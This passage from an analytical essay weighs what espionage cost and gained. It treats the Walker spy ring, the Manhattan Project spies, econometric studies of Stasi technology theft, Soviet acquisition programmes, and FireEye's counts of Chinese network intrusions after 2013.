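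John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviets the key lists. He walked into their embassy in Washington around the turn of 1968 and said he wanted to earn money. The material he brought included the next month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine (USNI News, 2014). Boris Solomatin, the senior Soviet intelligence officer there, could tell the list was genuine because its markings matched those on NSA papers that another spy had already supplied.

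The Soviets needed someone like Walker because the Navy's cipher machines were sound, but he came to them on his own, for his own reasons. The strength of the ciphers affected how they received him. If Solomatin's service had already been able to read the Navy's messages, it would have had much less reason to risk accepting a stranger who might have been an American trap.

Both the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024) and FBI Studies (2015) put Walker's earnings at about $1 million. Maneki reports that his ring is said to have helped the Soviets decipher more than a million naval messages, or about a dollar a message. The payments averaged less than $5,000 a month over 17 years, while the Berlin tunnel cost nearly $600,000 for each month it operated. This comparison leaves out the salaries of the officers who ran Walker. It also leaves out inflation,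 and adjusting for that would widen the gap.

The Navy's cipher machines had an enormous work factor, but almost any intelligence service could afford to buy secrets from an insider like Walker. The Soviets could have spent a fortune attacking the machines and learned less than he could give them on a sheet of paper.

Walker was also hard to catch because he had been a custodian of cipher material in the Navy, so the system relied on the person it needed to watch. Laura Heath, an Army major, wrote a thesis on the naval broadcasting system he compromised. In the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asks why it was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". Walker's own explanation, quoted by The Independent, was that the discount chain Kmart had better security than the Navy.

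Maneki tells a story that makes him sound less unfair. In the spring of 1984, while the ring was still active, an NSA chemist visited the warship *Mount Whitney*. The agency had supplied canisters designed to reveal tampering with the key lists inside. The custodian had taken out all the lists, instead of only the one he needed that day, and praised the canister's plastic bags as good for storing fish bait.

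Walker kept the key lists coming after he retired from the Navy by recruiting his friend Jerry Whitworth, who was also a communications specialist, as well as his brother and his son. The ring ended because his estranged wife, Barbara, telephoned the FBI in November 1984. The FBI arrested him the following May. All four men went to prison, and Whitworth was sentenced to 365 years. The Soviets lost a very valuable source, but only after using it for 17 years, and Americans suffered the worst consequences.

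Critics think the Navy should have noticed sooner. A second article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that twenty years of military "failures" should have made American officers suspicious. It compares those officers with the German admiral Karl Dönitz, whose experts assured him that his submarines' messages were safe while the British were reading them. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* makes a similar comparison. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, since military operations go wrong for many reasons, but the Navy did have years of chances to notice it.

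The harm to the United States is much less certain than the number of messages the Soviets could read. One senior intelligence official spoke of "unprecedented damage" to national security. But reading an enemy's naval orders is most valuable in wartime, and the two navies never went to war. The number of readable messages is therefore a poor measure of what the Soviets gained, and an even poorer guide to how a war would have gone.

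The ciphers did help, because they made the Soviets depend on a few people with access to the key lists. The Soviets' publicly known access ended when those people were arrested. By 1968, further improving the mathematics would have done nothing to stop Walker, but a rule that nobody could handle the lists alone would have made his work harder, at a fraction of the price of a new cipher machine.

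### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, protected its secrets partly through compartmentation, under which each person was supposed to know only what his own job required. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, wanted this rule applied everywhere. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bombs were designed, persuaded him to relax it for the scientists there. They met regularly to discuss the whole design, because they would have solved problems more slowly without one another's help.

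Compartmentation worked fairly well against David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos. He later testified that he did not know he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who worked for Soviet intelligence. Greenglass helped make moulds for the shaped explosives that squeezed the bomb's plutonium core. He could sketch a mould, but he did not understand the physics well enough to explain how to calculate one. Groves testified in secret in 1954 that the information from the Rosenberg ring had been of minor value.

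Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, worked on the theory of the same implosion. His work required him to know how the bomb fitted together, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it, with a sketch and dimensions. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist who took part in implosion experiments, had told the Soviets about implosion the previous autumn. Neither man knew the other was a spy, so the Soviets could check their accounts against each other.

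Compartmentation therefore reduced what one spy could steal but did not greatly reduce what the Soviets received. It could not keep the design from Fuchs, because he needed it to do his work. If Fuchs had been the only informed spy, removing him in 1944 might have made a large difference. But Hall was also spying, so the Soviets would still have known the central idea, although in much less detail.

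Security did little to determine how the Soviets obtained the bomb design in this case, because the alternatives to using agents were so poor. In 1945 nobody could buy a bomb, break into a computer network or photograph a design from the air. Fuchs and Hall also both volunteered to spy for the Soviets out of political conviction, Fuchs in Britain in 1941, before Los Alamos existed. The Soviet Union could have relied on its own physicists, helped by the official American account of the project published in August 1945, but neither was a quick substitute for drawings of a working bomb.

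The Soviets gave up little to run their atomic spies, and the spies were exposed too late to change that. According to NSA's history, Fuchs was the first atomic spy unmasked through VENONA, the American effort to decipher wartime Soviet intelligence messages. He confessed in January 1950, and his confession led to further arrests, including those of Greenglass and Rosenberg, though Hall was never tried. The Soviets had already exploded a bomb in August 1949.

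The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who could draw on Soviet evidence, estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that they had saved it one to two years. When Russians began to discuss the matter openly in the early 1990s, retired intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the bomb, while physicists who had worked on it stressed their own contribution.

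The limited supply of plutonium is a reason to prefer the lower figures. The Soviet Union's first production reactor started in June 1948, three years after Fuchs had delivered the design, and the first bomb test followed 14 months later. Even with a complete set of drawings, the Soviet Union could not test a bomb until it had enough plutonium. Soviet physicists could have made progress on their own design during those three years. In 1951 they tested one that was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

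The argument has limits because espionage also helped with the plutonium. Soviet intelligence began to receive reports from the West in 1941 and by early 1943 had shown some of them to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the bomb programme. They influenced his choice of methods well before his team built a reactor. The 1951 bomb came from people who had already studied and built the American design, so it is not evidence of how quickly they would have worked without that experience. A saving of one to two years is a reasonable estimate, but there is no way to test how long the Soviet programme would have taken without Fuchs.

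### One theft or a continuing supply

The Navy's messages and the bomb's design call for different kinds of protection. A million messages over 17 years, at an even rate, is nearly 5,000 a month. If a better check on key lists had exposed Walker a year earlier, the Soviets would have read almost 60,000 fewer messages, and if it had exposed him in 1976, they would have read about half as many. For the owner of a continuing flow of secrets like this one, security that only shortens the theft is valuable even if it doesn't stop the thief's first attempt.

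Fuchs needed to deliver the plutonium bomb design only once. Catching him in July 1945 would have protected the later weapons work he went on to betray, but he had already handed over the design. The owner of such a secret benefits from security that works before the first complete copy leaves. Even a high chance of catching the thief each year after that protects the secret only if the prospect deters him from stealing it.

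Preventing theft also achieves more for the owner of a flow of secrets than for the owner of a secret that others can discover. If Holloway's estimate is right, perfect security at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb by one or two years, because Soviet physicists would have developed it by themselves. For a discoverable secret like this, prevention is itself a way to buy time. The Soviets could not have discovered through research what orders the Navy was about to send its ships. Without a thief or a broken cipher, they could have inferred some of those orders by watching the ships, but they could not have read them.

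Messages usually lose value faster than designs. The Berlin tunnel was useful for early warning partly because a few people at the site scanned the busiest circuits for urgent news. Staff elsewhere finished the backlog in September 1958, more than two years after the tap ended. By then a recorded conversation might still help identify a Soviet unit or a nuclear scientist, but it could not warn of a move the Soviets had already made.

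VENONA is an exception because its messages were still worth deciphering decades after they were sent. The readable messages about spies in the United States dated from 1946 or earlier, and the Americans deciphered most of them years afterwards. Each translation took roughly a year of one person's work. The Americans continued until 1980, when the traffic was 35 years old, because a message that identifies a spy can stay valuable for as long as he is alive. So a cipher that delays an attacker by five years may be good enough for a ship's orders but far too weak for a list of agents, even if both travel over the same link.

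### Operations that the files do not show

All these cases became public because somebody discovered the operation. Barbara Walker telephoned the FBI, an ally warned the Americans about the bugs, and the Soviets led reporters through the tunnel. A key-list thief whose wife did not report him may never have entered the record. It is therefore risky to use these cases to estimate how often security fails or how long a typical theft lasts. The longest-running operations may be ones that nobody has found, or that governments still keep secret because the method works.

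Even the people who ran an operation can misunderstand it. In August 1956, the CIA's tunnel staff studied their recordings of the moment of discovery and concluded that the Soviets had found the tunnel by pure luck, without help from a spy in the American or British services. Heavy rain had damaged an old cable, and workmen had dug it up. CIA's *On the Front Lines of the Cold War* still describes this account of the digging as accurate. But the staff did not know about Blake, a Soviet spy whom the British exposed only in 1961. Anyone who had read only the 1956 study would have concluded that the attackers had kept the tunnel secret until the workmen found it.

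Much of the evidence was also never written down or is still in the archives. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, ordered his staff to write down as little as possible about the tunnel. The agency made only two copies of its internal history, and released the newly declassified version in 2007 (Aftergood, 2007, *Clandestine Services History*). The files of East German informants are unusually complete, but most of the Soviet side of these five cases is still missing, so outsiders cannot tell whether Soviet officers bugged the typewriters because they had failed against the ciphers or because the typewriters happened to pass through Soviet customs.

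Operations that a state considered and dropped leave even fewer records. If a Soviet officer in 1970 decided against targeting a laboratory because its security was good, the laboratory's guards never heard about it, and he had little reason to write a report. The American debate over whether to keep attacking Soviet ciphers is a rare documented example of such a decision, and the record survives because the agency that wanted to continue later wrote the history.

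## Statistical studies of technology theft under the Western embargo

East Germany's foreign intelligence service left a database of almost everything its informants in the West delivered on science and technology over two decades. Economists have used it to estimate what the stolen technology was worth to East German industry. A case history of one operation cannot show this combined effect of years of spying. Soviet papers that reached American intelligence in the early 1980s allow a rougher estimate for the Soviet Union.

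### The embargo

Soon after the Second World War, Western governments led by the United States stopped selling arms and weapons technology to the communist countries. They coordinated the embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Over the decades they extended it to "dual-use" products such as powerful computers, which had both civilian and military uses. They tightened it further after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

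The embargo blocked the simplest way to get Western technology, which was to buy it. A Soviet factory that wanted a forbidden computer had to do without, design its own, find a smuggler or ask the intelligence services. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a Soviet state committee bought what it legally could and asked the intelligence services for the rest. If that is accurate, it was standing policy to turn to espionage for technology that could not be bought legally.

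*The Farewell Dossier* is an account by Weiss, an American official who led a White House review of computer exports. In March 1974 President Nixon took the review's advice and banned sales of the largest machines. After that, Weiss writes, Soviet engineers had to build powerful computers themselves, with whatever help spies could provide. But the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had already set up its technology branch, Directorate T, in 1970. Trade also gave the spies cover. About a third of the 100 people in one Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The embargo gave the Soviets more reason to steal, but it probably also removed some of their opportunities to do so.

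### The Stasi's database

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the records of the Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security. Their 2017 working paper of the same title explains the method at length. The Stasi's database lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information. The first entries date from 1968, but all except about 1,500 arrived between 1970 and 1989.

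Stasi evaluators recorded when each item arrived, which informant sent it and what it was about. They identified 2,968 informants, many of them mid-ranking engineers in West German companies. Half of the informants delivered no more than four items. The most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

To match items to industries, Glitz and Meyersson used the evaluators' keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". Where possible, they assigned each of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of 16 economic sectors. An item counted towards a sector if it had at least one of that sector's keywords. This placed 151,627 items, about two thirds of them in computers and electronics. Matching is crude when an item has only five or six keywords, but a machine-learning classifier that used all the keywords led to nearly the same result.

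### From stolen items to productivity

Glitz and Meyersson then looked for an effect on total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. If two factories have the same number of workers and the same machinery, but one produces twice as much, its total factor productivity is twice as high. Better technology and better management both raise it. The economists calculated its growth as the growth in output per worker minus about a third of the growth in capital per worker. If output per worker rises by 9 percent and capital per worker by 12 percent, total factor productivity rises by about 5 percent.

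West German productivity was higher in most sectors. For each sector, the economists estimated how the gap changed over three years:

change in gap = ρ × stolen items + η × patent difference − θ × starting gap + sector effect + year effect

"Stolen items" means the number received over the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output. The difference between West and East German patent applications stands in for each side's own research. The starting gap is included because a country that is far behind tends to catch up faster. The sector effect removes lasting differences between sectors such as chemicals and textiles, and the year effect removes anything that affected all sectors at once.

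If stolen technology helped East Germany catch up, ρ should be negative. In the 2017 version it was −0.049, so one more item per million euros of output went with a gap about 5 percent smaller three years later. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, gives 7.3 points for the published version. Leaving out electronics, which the Stasi targeted most, barely changed the 2017 result.

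### Whether the spying caused the gain

Because the Stasi did not choose its targets at random, the regression could overstate or understate the effect of espionage. The Stasi may have sent informants to sectors that East German planners already expected to catch up, in which case the regression would credit espionage with gains that had other causes. A burst of West German invention could also widen the gap while giving informants more to steal, which would make espionage look useless.

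Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this problem with two "instruments", which are sources of variation in the number of stolen items that should be unrelated to a sector's prospects. For one, they predicted later deliveries from the sectors that informants already active in 1970 had served that year. This excluded later recruits, whom the Stasi might have placed strategically. In the 2017 version, this instrument gave an effect of −0.066.

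The other instrument used productive informants who stopped delivering, perhaps because they retired, lost their jobs or feared arrest. It gave an effect of −0.121, more than twice the original estimate. That figure would be too large if West German counterintelligence had caught informants mainly in sectors that were about to advance. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of this, but the database does not record why anyone stopped. They kept the smaller original estimate because neither instrument's result was statistically significantly different from it.

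They also ran placebo tests on 18 other developed countries, including Denmark and Japan, which should not have benefited from the stolen West German documents because they never received them. The number of items the Stasi received did not predict any statistically significant narrowing of the gap between these countries and West Germany. This makes it less likely that the East German result reflects something peculiar to West German industry in those years.

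West German productivity growth did not fall measurably in the sectors that lost the most information. The two Germanies hardly competed for customers, so East Germany could gain without taking sales from West German firms. CoCom's members feared military harm, which productivity statistics would not capture. A company could lose far more if the thief sells in the same market.

### The size of the gain

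In the published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 30 percent, for example, would have been 26 percent. Earlier drafts imply smaller reductions, about 6 percent in the 2017 version and about 9 percent in another. The published figure is the best available, but it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect because the estimate more than doubled after the 2017 draft.

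The gain was larger in electronics. The 2017 version estimates that West German productivity in electronics was 416 percent higher than East German productivity in 1989, and would have been 562 percent higher without espionage. Espionage therefore left East German electronics about 28 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been. The gap still widened, from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989.

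Stolen information helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close behind. In the 2017 version, the effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the largest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. East German engineers presumably had to understand most of a technology before a stolen document could help them with the rest. It is therefore most important to stop theft by capable rivals, who are usually also the hardest to stop.

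### A few valuable items

From 1980, the Stasi graded many of the items it received. It rated about two thirds of these average, nearly a quarter valuable and 2.8 percent very valuable. In 2017, Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect of each grade separately and found that a very valuable item narrowed the productivity gap about 70 times as much as a typical item had in the original regression. The average and valuable items, which made up 90 percent of those graded, had no statistically detectable effect.

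The pattern is not entirely consistent, because items that the Stasi considered of low value also seemed to help. The grades came from Stasi staff, and the economists had to guess many missing grades from the informant's usual record. But the published version still includes the finding that a few high-quality items produced most of the gain.

Reducing the number of thefts therefore does not necessarily reduce the loss, as with the engine maker's drawings. The effect depends on how well the thief can choose what to steal. A cut in volume should remove good and bad items alike if informants take whatever they come across, but informants working from a list of requests will give up the worthless items first. The Stasi worked in both ways, since many of its informants had narrow access but East German enterprises also sent in requests for particular technologies.

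Concentrated value can also help the defender, since guarding a few items closely costs less than guarding everything. But the owner has to know which items the thief values. The Stasi's evaluators made that judgment after they had the items, and they knew what the factories wanted.

### Import barriers and the Berlin Wall

Glitz and Meyersson write that East Germany relied more on espionage as the embargo tightened. Deliveries rose from 6,740 items in 1979 to 15,658 in 1988, which fits that account, although the rise began before Reagan took office. East Germany's leaders had also decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, which gave the Stasi a reason apart from the embargo to steal more.

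One of their 2017 tests examined whether theft replaced trade. If it did, theft should have brought the largest gains in the sectors where East Germany imported least compared with West Germany, but the gains were about equal across sectors. The economists suggest that stolen know-how may have been more useful to factories that could also import the matching equipment. So the embargo probably increased demand for stolen technology, but the data do not show that it made each item more valuable.

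In the 1950s, the Stasi often sent spies west among the many migrants leaving East Germany. The East German government unintentionally closed this route in 1961 when it built the Berlin Wall to keep its population in, and scrutiny at the border between the two Germanies increased. The Stasi then relied more on recruiting people who already lived in West Germany, particularly at universities.

This is a clear case of rerouting, but the database begins too late for anyone to compare what the migrants delivered before 1961 with what the recruits delivered afterwards, or to say how many years the Stasi lost in the change. The later records show only that the new route eventually worked well. A student recruited in 1965 needed time to graduate and find a job with access to useful secrets, but he might then have legitimate access for decades.

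### The return of 500 to 1

In an earlier summary based on a 2017 draft, ITIF put the return on East Germany's espionage at more than 500 to 1, with an €11 million programme producing €5.8 billion in gains. Those figures do give a ratio of 527 to 1, but both are uncertain.

The only budget that Glitz and Meyersson cite comes from Werner Großmann, the last head of the Stasi's foreign branch. He told a parliamentary committee that the branch spent about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year on operations at the end of the 1980s. This spending also covered political and military spying, which makes the return on industrial espionage look too low. But an operating budget probably leaves out salaries and certainly leaves out what factories spent turning stolen plans into products, so the return may instead look too high.

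The Stasi's own estimate of the benefit was much smaller, a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year. If we count the two currencies as equal, that is a return of about 48 to 1 on Großmann's budget. The return would be lower still at a realistic exchange rate, since the West German mark was worth more.

If better Western security had made the spying ten times as expensive and changed nothing else, ITIF's ratio would have fallen to about 50 to 1 and the Stasi's to about 5 to 1. A thief who cared only about money would have continued in both cases. In the attacker's choice formula, the cost, C, was so small relative to the value, V, that the West needed to lower the chance of success or slow the theft.

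These returns are averages, and informants differed greatly. A tenfold increase in cost could have made it pointless to run someone who delivered only four mediocre reports. But he supplied so little that the West would have gained almost nothing if the Stasi had dropped him. Staff time was also a tighter limit than money, since the Stasi's science and technology section had only about 260 full-time employees at the end of 1988.

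### Stolen technology and East German research

East German sectors that received more stolen information did less research of their own, judging by patents. In the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper, an increase of 1.4 items of stolen information per million euros of output was associated with a fall in later patent applications equal to about half the East German average. Their simulation therefore includes the additional patents that East German engineers would have applied for without stolen documents. These patents offset only a small part of the lost productivity, because patents had a weak and uncertain effect on productivity in the data.

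That may understate the damage. The regression measures effects three years later, but a research team that spends the 1970s copying may be held back by inexperience in the 1980s. Patents are also an imperfect measure of research, particularly when engineers have reason to hide where an idea came from.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, argues that the programme failed because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. In comments excerpted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, she credits it with early successes such as copying the IBM 360, a leading mainframe computer of the 1960s. But she says it stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s on advanced computing, especially memory chips.

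One of her examples shows how late stolen technology could arrive. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi to deliver documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip in 1987. Informants delivered chip samples and manufacturing information between May and September 1988, and the Stasi recorded the request as only partly fulfilled. A wait of about two years is serious for a chip-maker whose foreign competitors are already working on the next generation.

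Glitz and Meyersson reply that the programme was a success across the whole economy. The disagreement is partly about what would count as failure. Macrakis is right that East Germany did not become a leader in computing, and the widening electronics gap supports her. Glitz and Meyersson are probably also right that the country would have fallen further behind without theft. In the same excerpt, Meyersson calls espionage a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader". A defender who wants to stay ahead can tolerate this kind of theft more easily than one who wants to keep a weapon out of the thief's hands.

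### The Soviet programme

The best figures for the Soviet Union come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report is unsigned, but Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, hinted that the agency had prepared it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, he wrote that the recipient might find "the graphics and style familiar". The figures are Soviet, but American officials selected them while arguing for tighter controls.

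Some of the figures may come from the "Farewell" papers. Farewell was the French code name for Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He photographed 4,000 KGB documents for French intelligence, which shared them with the Americans in 1981.

According to the 1985 account, the Soviet Military Industrial Commission collected requests from weapons designers and passed them to several organizations. The intelligence services and their East European allies met 60 to 70 percent of the requests that the Soviets counted as fully satisfied. Scientific and academic bodies met about 20 percent, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade met about 15 percent. Some requests count more than once because several organizations contributed. The intelligence services had a part in about 90 percent of the acquisitions that the Soviets considered most significant to their military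 research, while the academic bodies accounted for about 5 percent.

The Soviets acquired roughly 100,000 documents each year, about 90 percent of them unclassified, and used only a fifth of the total in military research. They judged 5 to 10 percent of fulfilled requests to be among the most significant, but about three quarters of the most significant documents and hardware were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled.

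The Soviets claimed to have saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. Over the same five years, they set aside about half a billion roubles a year, or 2.5 billion in all, to acquire Western documents and equipment. These figures give a return below 1 to 1, compared with East Germany's 500 to 1. However, the Soviets may not have spent all the money, and the savings leave out capital costs and the military value of better weapons. The difference between the two countries' figures shows how much a claimed return depends on what someone chooses to count.

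The Soviets estimated that stolen documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development and $55 million worth of work. Most projects gained less. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that, of the 5,000 projects that benefited each year, 66 percent reached a higher technical level and 27 percent skipped or shortened a stage of research. The same article concludes that the Soviets still took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon. They seem to have used much of the time they saved to build better weapons, a gain that a measure of delay alone would not capture.

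Theft did not close the gap in computing. Weiss puts the Soviet lag in the 1970s at more than a decade. He cites Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who later put it at 15 years and noted that the country had never built its own supercomputer. Weiss attributes the lag to the 1974 export limits and the KGB's failure to obtain a design. But he also describes badly organized factories and weak quality control, and The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) reports that stolen technology often led the Soviets into technical dead ends. We therefore cannot tell from the lag alone how much the embargo contributed.

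### What partial security might have prevented

All these figures measure what theft yielded, not what better security would have prevented. Glitz and Meyersson simulate an East Germany without espionage to estimate the value of stopping every theft in every sector, but they do not estimate how much West German firms would have saved by stopping half of the thefts, or how much doing so would have cost them.

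The closest thing to a test of whether catching an informant reduced theft comes from informants who stopped delivering. In the 2017 version, sectors that lost productive informants in one three-year period received fewer items over the next three years. The Stasi evidently could not replace good sources at once, so a company that caught one might have suffered less theft for several years. But most of these informants probably stopped for reasons unrelated to security, and the Stasi may have had less need to replace an informant who retired than one whose arrest interrupted an urgent project.

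The Soviet figures may also show delay. In the early 1980s, the Military Industrial Commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors wholly or partly met about a third of them each year. The 1985 account treats this as a sign that Western security and export controls had an effect. Yet Weiss reports from the Farewell papers that Directorate T had met between two thirds and three quarters of its requests. The figures cover different sets of requests, but they may be compatible. If collectors fill a third of the outstanding requests each year, they will fill about 70 percent within three years. In that case, Western defences mostly delayed the Soviets, though some requests may have failed because nobody had the right informant.

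Western governments also used the Farewell papers against the collection programme as a whole, expelling or exposing about 200 Soviet officers and sources. Weiss says that Directorate T's operations in Europe collapsed. He proposed feeding the KGB doctored products, including computer chips and turbines that would later fail. He thought this would work even if the Soviets found out, because they would then distrust genuine material too. Weiss calls the scheme a great success, but he is describing his own idea and does not measure how much the Soviets lost.

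The Soviets could still get stolen Western technology from East European intelligence services, which had collected it for them since the 1970s. East Germany's Stasi was among the best of these services, and its deliveries rose by about 70 percent between 1983, when Vetrov was no longer a source, and 1988. Moscow may have been relying more on its allies after losing its own officers, or East Germany may simply have wanted more help with its chips.

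## Counts of Chinese network intrusions before and after outside pressure

When Western governments expelled Soviet officers in the 1980s, they had no monthly count of thefts to show what the expulsions achieved. By the 2010s, private security companies had something close to a monthly count of intrusions from China, because they investigated break-ins at many organizations and could often tell which group was responsible. One of these counts fell by more than 90 percent in about two years, while the American government was pressuring China and the Chinese government was reorganizing its army.

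### FireEye's count

In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant publicly tied years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. FireEye, which later bought Mandiant, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, between early 2013 and mid-2016. American organizations suffered 182 of them, and the other 80 were in 25 other countries.

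The monthly count of Chinese network intrusions peaked at just over 70 in September 2013, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). It was still above 70 in April 2014 but below five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*.

FireEye's chart counts every compromise active in a given month, so an intruder who stayed for ten months appears ten times. This is how the monthly figure could reach 70 even though 262 compromises over 40 months come to fewer than seven new ones a month. The figure can therefore fall because there are fewer break-ins or because victims discover them sooner. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the median time that intruders went undetected, across all its investigations, as 229 days in 2013 and 146 days in 2015. If break-ins had continued at the same rate, this change would have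 reduced the monthly figure by about a third, from 70 to about 45, but it had fallen to about 10 by September 2015. Earlier discovery therefore seems to explain only part of the fall, though this check is rough because the medians cover attackers of every kind.

The chart leaves out intrusions that nobody had found yet, so its last few months are less reliable than the rest. If half of all intrusions take at least 146 days to discover, about half of those that began in January 2016 were still undiscovered when FireEye published its study in June. The May 2016 figure of under five is therefore probably too low. The fall up to September 2015 is better established, because investigators had nine more months to find intrusions they had missed.

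### What caused the fall

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. About nine tenths of the fall in Chinese network intrusions had already happened by then, so the agreement cannot have caused the main decline. FireEye noticed another dip just before Xi's visit to Washington, and the Chinese may have arranged that dip to avoid embarrassment.

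FireEye credits Chinese military reform, public exposure of the hackers and action by the American government for the decline in intrusions, but does not credit better defences at the victims. In May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398, its first prosecution of foreign officials for hacking companies. Obama authorized sanctions for theft through hacking in April 2015. In China, Xi had taken personal charge of a new body for internet security in February 2014 and was cracking down on soldiers who used state resources for private gain.

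So many things changed in so short a time that one series of monthly figures cannot show how much each change mattered. Comparing countries might help, because American indictments should have protected American companies more than Japanese ones, while a Chinese army reform should have reduced intrusions everywhere. FireEye saw an overall fall across the United States and the 25 other countries, which slightly favours the Chinese explanation, but it did not publish separate monthly figures.

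In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016), a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the agreement, suggests how the two causes may have worked together. He points out that the costs the United States imposed or threatened were not large. But Xi's government learned from the indictments what some of its own units were doing, at a time when it wanted more control over them. If he is right, exposure worked mainly because the Chinese leadership already had a reason to act on it. The same indictments might achieve much less against a government that had ordered the theft and wanted it to continue.

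### Less theft, quieter theft or theft elsewhere

Some of the fall was probably a real reduction in theft. FireEye had a commercial interest in finding more attacks, but in August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about 10 percent of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. The heads of the NSA and the CIA also reported less Chinese hacking that year. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted to modernize its army and reduce corruption. The American indictment alleged that one state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Stopping private business of this kind would have helped the victims with little loss to the Chinese government.

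The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Mandiant had identified Unit 61398 partly because its members logged in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking network. A better-run organization would stop such mistakes and disappear from the count without giving up any targets. Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, thought the hackers might have been told to keep stealing whatever was worth it, but less obviously. This would explain the whole fall from 70 to 10 only if the share of intrusions that FireEye could see had dropped to a seventh of its earlier level. That seems a large drop for two years, but nobody outside the Chinese government can rule it out.

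There is less evidence that the thieves moved to other organizations. FireEye describes one group that apparently stopped attacking American organizations after 2014 and went on to compromise others in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hacked American servers. It also saw Chinese groups sending deceptive emails to targets in Russia, Vietnam, Mongolia and elsewhere in the region, but such spying had been going on for more than ten years. FireEye sees mainly its own customers' networks, so if a group moved from a customer to one of that customer's suppliers, the intrusion could have disappeared from the figures. FireEye would also not have seen a thief who recruited an employee instead of breaking into the network.

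FireEye concluded that the threat had become "less voluminous but more focused". Greg Austin, a researcher on Chinese cyber policy, described a move from "vacuum cleaner" spying, in which hackers copied everything and sorted it later, to more selective theft. If the material the Chinese hackers stopped taking was mostly worthless, the loss to American companies fell by much less than the number of intrusions, as the Stasi's records would suggest.

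FireEye lists cases from late 2015 to mid-2016 at 13 organizations, including four in the semiconductor industry. FireEye did not report seeing commercial files leave any of these networks during that period, although intruders had collected or packaged files at two of them. One group had broken into an American software company in December 2012, returned in 2014 to package data about navigation projects, and came back in early 2016, after the indictments and the agreement, to look at files from the same project.

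The evidence points to a large fall in the number of intrusions and a smaller fall in victims' losses. Neither is evidence that stronger defences work, since most victims' defences probably changed little between 2013 and 2015. The study is more relevant to the value of detection, because prosecutors could not have indicted anyone if investigators had been unable to identify Unit 61398 and describe its methods.

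### From the army to the Ministry of State Security

Chinese commercial espionage continued after the army reduced its hacking. Over the next few years, much of the work moved to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and its contractors. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still using intrusions to obtain American companies' trade secrets. That December, the Justice Department charged two hackers with working with a regional branch of the ministry to steal from companies through the firms that managed those companies' computers.

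These findings came from an administration that was preparing or already fighting a trade war with China, so it had a reason to emphasize violations. Investigators would also struggle to prove that a particular theft breaks the 2015 agreement. Navigation technology, for example, has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye notes that an investigator can't tell which purpose a theft served without seeing who used the data. A government can also deny that it "knowingly" supported a contractor.

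It is also unclear whether the army's retreat caused the ministry to start stealing. The ministry's branch in Jiangsu province had been targeting aircraft engines since 2010, when Unit 61398 was still active. As with Soviet spying on American diplomats, the state was using more than one route from the beginning. Pressure on the army may still have left the ministry with a larger share of the work.

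### The aircraft-engine case

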